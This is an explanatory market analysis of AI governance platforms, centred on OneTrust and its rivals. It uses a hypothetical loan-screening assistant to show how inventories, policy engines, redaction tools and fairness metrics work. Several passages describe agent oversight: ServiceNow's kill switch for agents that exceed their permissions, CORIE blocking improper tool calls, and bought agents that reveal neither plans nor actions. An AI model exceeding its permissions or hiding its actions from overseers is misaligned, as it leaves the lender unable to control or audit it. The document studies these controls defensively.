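# OneTrust and its rivals in AI governance software

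## What OneTrust sells for governing AI and how it works

An AI governance platform is software that lets an organisation record the AI systems it uses, assess their risks, apply its policies to them and keep proof that it did so. Its central part is an AI inventory, which lists the organisation's AI systems, models, agents and datasets, with the owner, purpose and status of each. The typical buyer is a large company, where the software is shared by legal, privacy and compliance staff who answer to regulators, security staff, and the data and engineering teams that build or buy the AI. Market analysts differ somewhat on what such a product should include. *AI Governance Demonstration* (Wiseman, 2026), a set of slides for OneTrust, presents three of their definitions. One includes an inventory, risk assessments and audits; another adds guardrails that act in real time; a third requires continuous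 monitoring for bias, drift and poor performance.

Most of these products arrange their questionnaires and reports around the same three texts. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and groups good practice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. OneTrust's current product, described in its *Ship AI Faster With Risk Control Where AI Runs*, comes with templates for all three.

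OneTrust sold privacy software before it moved into AI governance. Kabir Barday, who had managed products at the mobile-security firm AirWatch, launched the company in 2016, two years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and sold first to newly appointed chief privacy officers, according to Contrary Research. Its software collected website visitors' consent to cookies, kept inventories of the personal data a company held, ran privacy assessments and vetted vendors. John Heyman is now chief executive, according to OneTrust's September 2026 conference programme.

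AI Governance followed in May 2023. According to Metro Atlanta CEO's *OneTrust Introduces AI Governance Solution to Inventory, Assess, and Monitor AI Risk* (2023), customers would list their AI projects, models and datasets, assess them against texts such as the NIST framework, and monitor them for changes. At first only selected customers in an early access programme could use it. The design resembled that of the privacy software, with a list of things that carry risk, a questionnaire about each, and a file of the answers.

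### A loan-screening assistant goes through review

A hypothetical lender wants an AI assistant to screen loan applications. The assistant runs on another company's model, reads applicants' personal data and can call internal systems, such as the database of existing accounts. The EU AI Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a lender with European customers has good reason to document the assistant carefully.

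A proposed use of AI enters review through an intake form. OneTrust's *AI Governance Workflows Built for Audit Readiness* describes a form with separate fields for the owner, intended use, input data, output type, kind of human oversight, third-party dependencies and regulations that might apply. A product manager at the lender fills it in. Submitting it adds the assistant to the inventory, and the answers trigger further steps. Because the assistant uses personal data, the software opens a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the GDPR's structured review of the harm that a use of personal data could do. It also starts vendor tracking because the model comes from outside the lender. A customer-facing use goes into a higher risk tier, with a more demanding assessment.

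All of this depends on the answers teams give. Loan officers use the loan assistant and applicants never talk to it, so a product manager could honestly answer that it isn't customer-facing. The rule for customer-facing systems would then not trigger, even though the assistant helps decide who gets a loan. A careful lender would add a rule for any decision about an individual. The regulations field could also catch the case if whoever fills it in knows the AI Act. OneTrust advertises that the process doesn't rely on teams to self-report, which is hard to reconcile with a form that a team completes about its own project.

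The assessments collect more detail on which data the assistant reads and why, what could go wrong for applicants, and what the model's maker promises about security and retention. They produce a risk rating, a list of risks and some proposed safeguards. OneTrust's 2026 data sheet shows this stage leading to a fast track, a slower track or rejection. The lender relies on outsiders as well as its own staff to answer candidly. The model's maker may be the only one who knows what data went into training, and a vendor questionnaire records only what the maker chooses to answer.

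Rules that the customer sets in advance then route each proposal to reviewers, who decide on it. A low-risk tool gets a short review, while the loan assistant's review can involve legal, privacy, security, compliance and business leadership. The software logs each decision with its rationale, the time and the person accountable. The logistics company Kuehne + Nagel uses the same central intake for its employees' proposals and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk classes, according to a March press release (OneTrust, 2026). An AI agent that would classify the risk, apply policies and pick the reviewers was still planned in June 2026, when Wiseman labelled it "Next".

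Approval brings controls with it. A control is a specific safeguard that must be in place, with an owner and a way of testing it; for the lender, the obvious one is that a loan officer reviews every refusal before it goes out. The choice of controls comes from the company's policies, which the software stores in a structured form. In the scheme of OneTrust's *AI Policy Management*, each policy has four parts:

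- a statement of what the company permits, restricts or forbids;
- conditions that determine when the statement applies, such as the risk tier, the country or the sensitivity of the data;
- the controls and proof that a system needs before approval;
- a record of any exceptions.

So the lender could write the control "a person must review refusals" and attach it to every system above a certain tier, and it would appear automatically on the loan assistant's record.

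OneTrust maps each control to every framework it helps to satisfy. The review of refusals can count towards the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 at once. The control has a testing schedule, a current status and links to evidence, meaning records which show that it exists and that someone tested it. The owner enters a test result once, and it appears in every report that refers to the control, which saves a good deal of work. But if the head of underwriting records a pass without looking at any refusals, the false pass appears in three reports.

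Suppose the reviews lapse in August because two loan officers leave. A failed control or missed review goes to a named owner with a due date, and the case stays open through repair and escalation until someone closes it. If the lender temporarily accepts the gap, the exception record should name the rule, the reason, the substitute safeguards, the approver and an expiry date. After a material change, such as a new version of the model, the lender needs new evidence only for the controls the change affects. The difficulty is noticing the change, because the model's maker can update a hosted model without the lender doing anything. The old approval stands unless a technical signal reveals the change or a diligent owner reports it.

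The log records every action with a timestamp and a name. When an auditor or regulator asks, the lender can produce a package sorted by framework, period or legal requirement. The log is strong evidence of who approved what and when, but its evidence on whether the assistant treats applicants fairly can be no better than the tests and answers that people put into it.

A buyer should also check OneTrust's references to laws and frameworks. OneTrust cites Article 61 of the EU AI Act for monitoring systems after they reach the market, but that is the draft's numbering, and the adopted law covers this in Article 72. OneTrust also describes the NIST category GOVERN 6 as covering risk tolerance, but it covers third-party software and data, the part this lender would most need to look up. These errors are on a marketing page, and the templates inside the product may well be right. Still, OneTrust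 warns in the data sheet that its materials do not guarantee compliance with the law.

### What the software can see and stop

Governance that relies on forms is limited to what people report. Wiseman describes the remedy as a move from "attestation-based governance to signal-based governance", which relies less on statements from system owners and more on data from the machines that run the AI. OneTrust took a step in this direction in 2025, when it linked its inventory to Unity Catalog, where Databricks customers list their data and models, and began enforcing data policies inside Databricks and another data platform, Snowflake.

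The software first searches a customer's Amazon, Microsoft and Google accounts for models, agents and datasets, using limited access rights, and copies their details into the inventory, as OneTrust's *Runtime Controls* explains. The customer sets how often this "continuous" discovery runs. OneTrust added agent detection on the three companies' AI services in its Winter '26 release, and its *Evolving Privacy Programs with AI* presents this as a replacement for periodic attestations. If the lender's engineers had put the loan assistant on Amazon's service, Bedrock, without filling in the intake form, a scan should find it.

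A scan of cloud accounts is much less likely to find an AI feature that a supplier has switched on inside the lender's loan-processing package, or a chatbot that an employee opens in a browser. To find these, the method in OneTrust's *AI Discovery and Registry* combines integrations, vendor reviews, procurement records and attestations from system owners, so it again depends on people's answers. The gap is real. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline from OneTrust's own survey.

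The policy engine checks what discovery finds. It stores a company's policies as rules that a computer can apply. OneTrust's examples are restricting access when a model requests a sensitive dataset, flagging a change in the behaviour of a third-party model, and opening a case when performance diverges across protected groups. OneTrust's *0 to Scaled AI Governance Maturity Roadmap* (2026) describes a case in which a new customer-service agent appears. The software detects unprotected sensitive personal data, reports a violation of the EU AI Act and recommends redaction. It then confirms that a redaction guardrail is in place and produces a system card, a short document describing the agent. OneTrust defines an enforcement action as an automated response to a triggering condition, so "enforcement" can mean just sending the owner a message with a recommended action.

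OneTrust announced the stronger kind of enforcement in its March 2026 release. The release included agent detection, a manager and library for AI policies, and guardrail enforcement, which checks the filters on a customer's AI platforms and can apply protections such as blocking personal data. SiliconANGLE's *OneTrust expands platform with real-time AI governance and agent oversight capabilities* (2026) described the release much as the company did and reported no test of it. OneTrust's *Runtime AI Governance Demo Video* previews guardrail enforcement on Bedrock. According to OneTrust's listings, the functions do not all cover the same platforms.

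| Function | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding agents or models | Bedrock | Foundry | Vertex | Unity Catalog |
| Showing evaluation results | Bedrock, AgentCore | Foundry | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Yes |
| Searching interaction logs for personal data | Bedrock | Foundry | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ready-made starting points for policies | Bedrock | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

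A lender whose assistant runs on Google's platform would therefore get an inventory entry and evaluation scores, but would have to ask OneTrust about log searches and guardrails.

AI Guard is a software development kit (SDK), a code library that the lender's programmers build into the assistant. OneTrust documents it in more technical detail than anything else in this layer. According to OneTrust's *AI Guard*, the assistant sends each piece of text to a classification service that runs on the lender's own infrastructure. The service checks the text against more than 300 patterns for data such as Social Security numbers, card numbers and credentials, and returns any matches. The library then allows, redacts or blocks the text according to rules the programmers wrote.

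OneTrust's *Redact Sensitive Data* gives the code. A rule that redacts phone numbers replaces the number in "Call me at 321-507-0525 or email me" with asterisks. A rule that blocks Social Security numbers replaces the entire message with an empty string after a single match, whatever the other rules allow. The programmers can run the same check on the model's replies, with different rules. The text stays with the lender, and only counts of matches and actions go to OneTrust's cloud, by default once an hour.

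OneTrust is more open about AI Guard's limits in its developer documentation than in its marketing. The documentation describes AI Guard as "optimized for development and testing workloads", and OneTrust does not recommend it for the large volumes of text that externally facing applications generate. In August 2026 OneTrust's *FAQ* still carried that advice, while the product page promotes the kit for protecting AI workflows at runtime. The *FAQ* also says that if the classification service goes down, the library raises an error and the customer's application has to handle it, "for example, by passing text through unclassified". Customers cannot yet use their own classification profiles, although the overview of AI Guard promises them, so AI Guard might miss the lender's in-house format for account numbers. The lender can mask phone numbers without loss, but it has to leave incomes and repayment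 histories unmasked because the loan assistant needs them for the decision.

Masking text also doesn't limit what an agent can do. The loan assistant can make tool calls, which are requests to another system, for example to read a database or send a payment. On 29 September 2026 OneTrust announced CORIE (Contextual Orchestration for Reasoning, Intelligence, and Evidence) to check these calls. According to the announcement, *OneTrust CORIE™ Governs AI Agents at Machine Speed* (IT Business Net, 2026), CORIE turns a company's policies, consent records and past decisions into rules, then uses them to allow each call, stop it or flag it for a person. In OneTrust's example, a marketing agent requests data it may not use. CORIE refuses the call before the model sees the data, and records the request and the policy behind the refusal. The loan assistant might similarly request an applicant's marketing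 profile, which the applicant never agreed to let the lender use for credit decisions. OneTrust keeps the checking system separate from the agent, so the agent does not judge its own requests.

It is unclear whether customers can use CORIE today. OneTrust "introduced" it without a release date, a price or a list of supported systems, and in early December 2026, unlike AI Guard, it had no public technical documentation. CORIE is therefore best treated as an announcement. OneTrust describes something similar in its 2026 data sheet, an enforcement layer for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. That layer filters which tools an assistant can reach and logs each decision. OneTrust did not explain how the two relate when it announced CORIE.

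The AI features in the November 2026 release give companies more information about their AI systems. IT Business Net's *OneTrust’s Fall ’26 Release Brings Continuous Governance into Enterprise Workflows* (2026) lists a library of facts about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products like the loan assistant run on; an interactive map of the links between systems, risks and controls; and dashboards for usage, cost-related token counts and personal data in outputs. The library may be the most useful of these to the lender because it includes signs that a provider is about to retire a model, and a forced change of model should reopen an approval.

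### What a privacy company brings to the job

OneTrust's product grew out of its privacy-compliance software, and the main benefit is that customers can reuse old records. A lender that bought OneTrust for the GDPR may already have a map of where applicants' data sit, the consents that cover them, earlier DPIAs and a file on each vendor. OneTrust says intake can draw on all of these. It also says that more than 200 connectors add to the data map by finding and classifying sensitive data, and that privacy, risk and AI teams work from the same records instead of separate copies. These records can partly help reviewers check whether forms are truthful. If a product manager writes that the assistant uses no personal data, but the data map shows that it reads the applications database, a reviewer has grounds to send the form back.

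OneTrust can also sell its AI product to its existing customers. Contrary Research finds that OneTrust usually enters a company through the privacy or legal team and then spreads to other departments, so the AI product often reaches people who already know the software. OneTrust's *AI Governance at Enterprise Scale* argues that a company that buys separate specialist tools ends up combining inventories, assessments and evidence by hand. The argument is self-interested, but it is fairly persuasive for a lender with one small privacy team. It is less persuasive for a company whose data maps are out of date or in another vendor's software.

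OneTrust's privacy background helps least with evaluating the model itself. A DPIA covers which data go in, for what purpose and with what risk to people, but not how often the assistant turns down a borrower who would have repaid. OneTrust can display scores for quality, toxicity and bias, but Wiseman presents this as support for the evaluation frameworks that the AI platforms already have. OneTrust's own "compliance evaluators", which would test a system against safety, bias and regulatory requirements, were still marked "Next" in June 2026, although Metro Atlanta CEO had reported at the launch three years earlier that OneTrust was already offering continual evaluation of models and training data for drift, bias, fairness and accuracy. The policy engine can open a case when the loan assistant refuses one group of applicants more often than another, but the lender, its cloud platform or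 some other product has to measure the refusals first. Some rivals began with tools for testing models and have the opposite problem.

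## How rivals built on other kinds of software differ

Most makers of AI governance platforms started from a product they already sold, and each new product builds on the old one's records. OneTrust's platform is privacy-native, meaning it grew out of privacy-compliance software. GRC-native products grew out of governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which large companies use to track risks, controls and audits across the whole business. ML-native products grew out of tools that test and monitor machine-learning models. Credo AI and Collibra fit none of these types, since Credo AI wrote its software for AI governance from the start and Collibra started with data catalogues. Each product would keep a different record of the lender's loan-screening assistant.

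### ServiceNow treats AI as an IT asset

ServiceNow sells software that runs the internal work of large companies, mainly their IT support. Its customers keep a register of IT assets, which lists servers and applications, the links between them, and the team that looks after each. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower adds AI to that register. The loan assistant is listed as an asset, linked to the database it reads and the lending process it supports. If the accounts database fails, IT staff can see that loan screening will stop too, which they could rarely learn from a privacy record.

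ServiceNow's first version, launched in 2025, monitored only AI on the company's own platform, according to Techzine (2026). The May 2026 expansion added 30 integrations. Constellation Research's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* says these include Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and business applications from SAP, Oracle and Workday. An assistant running on Amazon's Bedrock should therefore enter the register without anyone filling in a form, much as it would with OneTrust. The links to business applications could also help with AI features that suppliers switch on inside their own packages, but only if those links cover the lender's loan software.

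The expansion also added identity control. ServiceNow had bought Veza, whose software maps which people, accounts and machines can reach which systems. An agent works under an account with permissions, as an employee does. If an engineer gave the loan assistant permission to change account balances when it only needs to read them, Veza's map should show the extra permission before the assistant uses it, and the lender can remove it. APMdigest reports that AI Control Tower can also detect when an agent exceeds its permissions and shut it down in real time.

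ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, calls this "the kill switch". According to Fortune (2026), it can pause, redirect or stop any agent anywhere in a company, and ServiceNow offered the product free for a year, a deal it valued at $2 million. Before the launch, Techzine had called the kill switch ambitious and technically very challenging. ServiceNow controls the agents on its own platform, but to stop one in the lender's Amazon account, it needs the rights to stop agents there and a connector that can send the order.

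Identity control would not stop a loan assistant that turns down too many good borrowers, because the assistant stays within its permissions. Fortune reports that ServiceNow's product also detects bias as it happens. Detecting bias in lending requires a record of each decision and of the group each applicant belongs to. A register of IT assets holds neither, so ServiceNow would have to get both from the loan system.

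### Measuring the model's decisions

An ML-native tool starts from those decisions. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and the assistant approves 30 of the women and 50 of the men. The simplest fairness check divides one approval rate by the other:

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

IBM's *Fairness evaluations* calls this ratio the impact score and gives it a lower bound of 0.8, so the assistant fails. With the men's rate at 50%, it would have to approve 40 of the women to pass. IBM also lets the customer set a minimum number of decisions, because a gap between small groups could easily be luck. Chance could produce three approvals out of ten for one group and five out of ten for the other, but it would rarely produce the same gap in rates between two groups of a hundred.

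The ratio does not show whether the refusals were mistakes. Suppose all 30 of the approved women repay. If 45 of the 100 women would have repaid, the assistant wrongly refused 15 of those 45, a false negative rate of one third. If only the 30 would have repaid, it wrongly refused no one, and the ratio is still 0.6. IBM can also compare false negative rates between groups, but that requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender never learns about the people it refused.

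The 0.8 threshold comes from American hiring rules. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate has generally suffered "adverse impact". The rule has lost much of its official backing. In June 2026 a Justice Department opinion concluded that the guidelines containing it were unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. In lending, Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided in April to stop using this kind of statistical analysis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For an American lender, 0.8 is now closer to an internal policy than a federal test, though it is still a sensible point at which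 to examine the model more closely.

IBM's own monitor uses a more elaborate method than the division above. According to IBM's *Calculating fairness*, it runs every hour on the most recent logged decisions. It copies each woman's application, changes the sex to male and nothing else, and sends the copy to the model. It does the reverse with the men's applications, then compares the enlarged groups.

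This can give a very different answer. If the assistant decides on income alone, every copy gets the same decision as its original. The male group, with the relabelled women added, then has 50 + 30 approvals out of 200, or 40%. The female group, with the relabelled men added, has 30 + 50 out of 200, also 40%. The gap disappears, although the assistant still approved 50 real men and only 30 real women. If the assistant instead approves ten more women when the software relabels them as men, the male group's rate rises to 45%, and the lender knows that the assistant reacts to sex itself. Both comparisons are useful, but a compliance officer needs to know which one the dashboard shows.

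The lender also has to record applicants' sex to run either comparison. If the model doesn't use sex as an input, IBM's software can search for other inputs that stand in for it. IBM's example, for age, is the profession "student", which suggests a young applicant. IBM's formula subtracts the reference group's approval rate from the monitored group's, so a negative result, here 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, means the monitored group is approved less often. IBM's documentation wrongly describes a negative result as a benefit to that group.

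These measurements suit older kinds of model better than chat-style assistants. For generative AI, IBM's *Disparate impact evaluation metric* covers only text classification, in which the model picks a label. That works if the loan assistant answers "approve" or "refuse", but if it writes a paragraph of advice for the loan officer, someone has to convert that into a label first.

IBM also sells tools for acting on these measurements. According to its documentation, watsonx.governance combines three older products: OpenScale, which evaluates models; AI Factsheets, which keeps a record of each model; and the model-risk features of OpenPages, IBM's GRC product. People make decisions in the OpenPages part. IBM describes the Governance console as a GRC suite that displays fairness, quality and drift (the gradual change of a model's behaviour or its data), raises an alert when a measurement falls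 below its threshold, and moves AI systems through an approval process. When the loan assistant's score drops to 0.6, the alert can appear alongside the assistant's approvals, risks and applicable regulations. The lender can design a workflow that sends the assistant back for review.

IBM's product is thus both ML-native and GRC-native, at least for a customer that buys both of its licences, one for managing models and one for risk and compliance. A customer's console may include only some of the risk modules. The factsheets collect details only of models that the customer "explicitly" tracks, in IBM's words, so an assistant that nobody registered has no factsheet or fairness score.

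For conventional models, IBM also offers "active debiasing", which changes a model's output while it is running. A lender should consult its lawyers before turning this on, since correcting for sex bias can mean treating applicants differently based on their sex.

Holistic AI, which has roots in research at University College London, is the purer example of an ML-native rival. It tests models for bias, robustness and how they respond to hostile prompts. It also publishes the code for some of its measurements as open source, so a lender's data scientists can check the calculations. It has added a discovery feature that searches a company's systems for undeclared AI. Its central record is therefore a list of AI systems with their test results. For the loan assistant, it would supply the measurements that OneTrust has to get from elsewhere, but it would record much less about which consents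 cover the applicants' data or which manager accepted the risk after a poor test result.

### Credo AI's registry and Collibra's data catalogue

Credo AI organises its registry around the use case, here "screen loan applications", and tags each one with the models and vendors behind it. If the lender uses the same supplier's model for loans, complaints and marketing, it should be able to find all three uses with one tag when the supplier changes its terms. Ready-made policy packs, each covering one law or standard, then attach requirements to the use case. Credo AI says it automatically updates its packs for the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. In September 2026 it also adopted AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents. This matters for an assistant that can call internal systems, because a general management standard gives little guidance on what a particular agent may do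 with a particular tool.

The evidence comes partly from people and partly from engineers' tools. Credo AI lists connections to MLflow and Weights & Biases, where data scientists log their experiments, and to Fiddler, which monitors models in use. It says it takes in "evaluation signals" through these connections, so the lender would probably still rely on another product to calculate the fairness ratio, as it would with OneTrust. The registry's advantage is that the result is already attached to a use case, a model and a vendor.

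Collibra's central record is the dataset. Its data catalogue lists a company's data with definitions, owners and lineage, which is where each field came from and how it was changed. The catalogue helps people find errors that privacy and fairness checks can easily miss. For example, a bank may hold three fields called "income": one before tax, one after tax, and one typed in by a branch clerk six years ago. If the loan assistant reads the wrong one, it refuses people who can afford the loan, even though no personal data leaks. Someone can find the mistake by following the field's lineage.

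Collibra has been expanding beyond its data catalogue. Gayton (2026), in *Collibra brings runtime governance to enterprise AI agents*, describes its move into controlling agents while they work, using context about the data that many agents can reuse. In October 2026 Collibra bought trail ML, a Munich company whose software helps organisations document their AI systems and prepare for the EU AI Act. This adds something the catalogue lacks, because a regulator would ask about more than the data the loan assistant uses. However, the catalogue helps only with the data it covers, and the assistant can still make bad decisions from perfectly documented data.

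### Credo AI's case against OneTrust

Credo AI tells OneTrust's customers to switch from "checkbox privacy" to "AI-native governance". Writing for the company in August, Sanders (2025) argued in *Outgrown OneTrust for AI Governance?* that OneTrust began with privacy and consent checklists and only added AI features afterwards. On its comparison page, Credo AI criticises OneTrust for fixed review stages, closed integrations, weak links between vendors and use cases, and risk assessments that lean towards privacy and security.

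The complaint about fixed stages was reasonable when Sanders made it. OneTrust more or less conceded the point in its March 2026 press release, when it described the new features as a shift from "static compliance workflows to a continuous control plane". OneTrust now offers agent detection and guardrail checks, so "static" no longer describes its software, though it is less clear how far customers have moved to the new features.

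"Closed" looks wrong on the public record, since the same release lists integrations with Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker, two Microsoft services, Databricks and Google Vertex. However, Credo AI names more of the tools that data scientists use daily. It also says that customers found OneTrust's integrations hard to work with, which a list of product names can't disprove. OneTrust's *Runtime Controls* describes a map that connects models, agents, datasets and use cases, and OneTrust's intake process opens a vendor record when a model comes from outside. A lender could check these links in a demonstration by asking to see every use of one supplier's model.

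The complaint that OneTrust leans towards privacy is the best supported. AI Guard looks only for sensitive data in text, and OneTrust's own evaluators for safety and bias were still only planned in June. But slides from OneTrust (2026) list rules that can trigger an evaluation of a model, so the product is no longer confined to privacy. Credo AI has a similar weakness, since it too describes importing evaluation results from other tools.

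The evidence about ease of use is thin. Credo AI quotes a head of risk at a "global insurer" who found OneTrust's AI module "complex and resource-heavy", and a financial company that cut "governance friction" by 60%. It names neither customer and does not define friction. Credo AI picked these quotations for its own sales page, so they can show that some customers are dissatisfied, but not how common dissatisfaction is.

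Credo AI also says that many of its customers keep OneTrust for privacy. That is a fair answer to a company with a large OneTrust installation, but the loan assistant's DPIA would stay in OneTrust while its AI risk assessment moved to Credo AI. OneTrust warns buyers about splitting work between tools in this way.

### Different routes to runtime enforcement

All these vendors want to do more than keep records, and several are adding runtime enforcement, which checks an AI system while it operates and allows, alters or blocks what it does. ServiceNow promoted its kill switch in May 2026. Collibra moved into agent controls and OneTrust announced CORIE, its check on tool calls, within a week of each other in September. Companies are handing work to agents faster than they can supervise them. In a OneTrust survey reported by IT Business Net, 87% of respondents said their organisations encourage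 the use of agents, and 47% said they had clear governance, oversight and controls. OneTrust has a commercial interest in that gap, but its rivals clearly expect demand for agent controls too.

Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), which assessed 23 products from public evidence, also finds that the product types are converging. It warns buyers to distinguish how much AI a product can list from how much it can control. One product may show all the lender's AI on one screen but be able to stop only what runs on two cloud platforms. Another may reliably block a tool call but contain no information about the legal duty behind the rule.

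Each product's origins still affect which problems it can detect. If the loan assistant requests an applicant's marketing profile, a system built on privacy software holds the consent record that makes the request improper. A system built on identity software flags a violation only if someone has already barred the assistant's account from that data. If the assistant approves fewer women over the summer, IBM's or Holistic AI's software can measure the drop, while the others need someone to supply the figures. A large lender may well use several of these products, and the vendors partly plan for this. Credo AI connects to ServiceNow, and OpenPages can import models from Amazon's SageMaker.

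None of them can observe much of what happens inside an agent that the lender buys ready-made. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* says such a customer gets "a capability boundary and a set of claims about behavior". The agent may reveal neither its plan nor its individual actions. The lender can still restrict which of its own systems the agent reaches and track whom the agent approves. Identity control and outcome testing therefore suit such agents better than any method that depends on reading the agent's reasoning.

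| Vendor | Grew out of | Central record | Can test or stop | Likely gap for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneTrust | Privacy compliance | AI systems tied to personal data, consents and vendors | Redacts personal data, checks guardrails; tool-call checks announced | Measuring who gets a loan |
| ServiceNow | IT workflows and GRC | AI as part of the IT asset register | Limits agents' access, shuts agents down | Unfair refusals that break no permission |
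| IBM | Model monitoring and GRC | Use cases with model factsheets | Computes fairness, quality and drift; raises alerts | Unregistered models, free-text advice |
| Holistic AI | Model testing | AI systems with test results | Tests bias, robustness and responses to hostile prompts | Consents and business approvals |
| Credo AI | AI governance | Use cases tagged with models and vendors | Scores risk, brings in other tools' test results | Detailed privacy records |
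| Collibra | Data catalogue | Datasets with definitions and lineage | Moving into controls on agents | Bad decisions from good data |

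## How analysts and buyers rank OneTrust

Forrester and Gartner, research firms that advise large companies on which technology to buy, disagree about OneTrust. Forrester left it out of an evaluation of AI governance products in August 2025, while Gartner placed it in the middle of the field in June 2026. The firms also used different rules for deciding which products to compare.

### Forrester's evaluation

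Forrester scored ten vendors on 19 criteria, according to Collibra. Credo AI and IBM were the only Leaders, the top group, and Collibra was a Strong Performer, one step below. The criteria covered both the current product, such as its catalogue of AI systems and its compliance audits, and the vendor's strategy, including pricing and planned features. Forrester also collected feedback from customers. Credo AI says it received the highest possible score in 12 criteria, including "AI Quality and Testing Workflows". A product can apparently score well on that criterion by organising tests that other software runs, as Credo AI's does.

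OneTrust missed the threshold for inclusion in Forrester's evaluation. *The Forrester Wave*, Spotlight's summary of the evaluation, gives two reasons: OneTrust had too little mindshare among Forrester's enterprise clients, and its product was not complete enough. Mindshare here means how often clients mention a vendor when they ask Forrester for advice. It measures reputation, and a company known for privacy software can easily lack it for a newer product. The incomplete product is the more serious problem, but Spotlight does not list the missing functions.

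Forrester also did not consider anything released after 14 May 2025. OneTrust added agent detection and guardrail enforcement after that date, so Forrester evaluated a product that mostly kept inventories and ran assessments.

A few months later Forrester evaluated privacy software and ranked OneTrust first. OneTrust reports the highest overall scores for both product and strategy, and full marks in seven of eight AI-related criteria, including AI risk assessment and AI model management. The two results are compatible because the second evaluation compared OneTrust with other privacy products, few of which compete with Credo AI or IBM on AI. But the lender's privacy officer could cite Forrester in favour of OneTrust while its head of data science cited Forrester against it.

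Spotlight reports that Forrester considers starting with governance as a core mission the strongest predictor that a vendor will have a complete product. Credo AI fits this theory, but IBM, the other Leader, does not, because its product combines older tools. Gartner's results fit the theory even less well.

### Gartner's Magic Quadrant

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 16 June 2026. It plots each vendor on a chart by two scores. The vertical axis, ability to execute, usually covers the quality of the current product, the company's finances and sales, and its customers' experience. The horizontal axis, completeness of vision, covers how well the vendor understands where the market is going and what it plans to build. OneTrust describes the chart in enough detail to locate all 13 vendors on it.

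| Group | Ability to execute | Completeness of vision | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Higher | Higher | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |
| Challengers | Higher | Lower | Holistic AI |
| Visionaries | Lower | Higher | OneTrust, Airia, ModelOp, Credo AI, Monitaur |
| Niche Players | Lower | Lower | SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI, Saidot |

Among the Visionaries, Gartner rated OneTrust and Airia slightly above ModelOp on execution, with Credo AI and Monitaur lower. It rated OneTrust below Holistic AI and all three Leaders. OneTrust writes that Gartner recognised it for "its execution and vision", which is generous because Visionaries are by definition in the lower half of the chart for execution.

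OneTrust's background in privacy cannot fully explain its position, since Truyo also sold privacy software before AI governance. It is also unclear why Credo AI fell from Forrester's top group to the lower part of Gartner's Visionaries. Gartner's execution score tends to favour large, well-financed companies, which would help IBM and ServiceNow against a specialist, but Truyo is small too. The reasons should be in the full report, where Gartner lists strengths and cautions for each vendor. OneTrust's page about the ranking leaves out the ones Gartner listed for OneTrust, but the company supplies the report on request. The lender should read the cautions before looking at the chart.

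Collibra is not among the 13 vendors on Gartner's chart, although Forrester had scored it a year earlier. A lender that drew up its shortlist from the chart would miss Collibra.

The companion report, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), compares the same vendors on 13 capabilities. They fall roughly into these groups:

- records: AI discovery and registry, data usage mapping, AI usage reporting, evidence collection and audit trail;
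- decisions and rules: workflow and approvals, compliance risk management, policy management and enforcement, and dynamic risk scoring;
- fit with the business: interoperability, AI value tracking, a business-friendly user experience and ease of implementation.

None of the 13 is specifically about testing a model's accuracy or fairness, although Gartner may count some of that under compliance risk. This helps OneTrust, which is weakest at such testing.

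Gartner also scores each vendor for four uses: risk and compliance, security, governance operations, and agent governance. Holistic AI, a Challenger, reports the highest score for risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5. It therefore beat all three Leaders at the use that matters most to the lender's compliance staff, who could not have seen this from the chart. Holistic AI also reports a top-three score for agent governance, 3.81. OneTrust's page and press release about the ranking include none of its scores for the four uses.

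Gartner dated the chart May 2026, so it could take account of OneTrust's March release but not of CORIE, which OneTrust announced in September.

### Other rankings, and what vendors do with them

*IDC MarketScape* (Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy, 2025), from a third research firm, examined 20 AI governance vendors and required each to have at least 25 customers worldwide, a low bar that reflects how young the market is. It named Microsoft a Leader, and IBM reports that it was named one too. Microsoft distributes a version of the study that profiles only Microsoft. In November 2025 OneTrust also announced that IDC had named it a Leader, but in a study of privacy software that a hurried buyer could easily mistake for the AI governance one. OneTrust (2025) says IDC compared 16 vendors in that study and praised OneTrust's "deep AI governance and automation".

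Forrester has since published an overview of "responsible AI" software that covers 30 vendors. *Responsible AI fails without a governed data layer*, by RecordPoint, one of those vendors, describes a guide to nine uses and fifteen functions, not a ranking. When Forrester announced the project, it complained that vendors were selling many different products as "AI governance". Forrester's *Responsible AI*, which collects its newer posts, included no new ranking of AI governance products up to late November 2026, so Forrester's latest ranking in this market still reflects products as they were more than 18 months ago.

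There is less evidence of what buyers think. In IT Brand Pulse's survey of brand reputation, *Brand Leader Report AI Governance Platforms March 2026* (2026), IBM's OpenPages came first as market leader with 25.9% of votes, and Credo AI came first for innovation with 24.1%. No brand dominates, since roughly three in four respondents chose another brand in each case. Such votes also depend heavily on which names people already know.

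Analysts learn about products mainly from the vendors and their customers. Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy describe their sources as surveys and interviews with vendors, public information and users' experiences. This is a reasonable way to learn whether an approval process works smoothly or whether customers regret the purchase. But a high score does not mean that a lender refused fewer good borrowers after installing the software, because the criteria that analysts and vendors have published do not include harm prevented.

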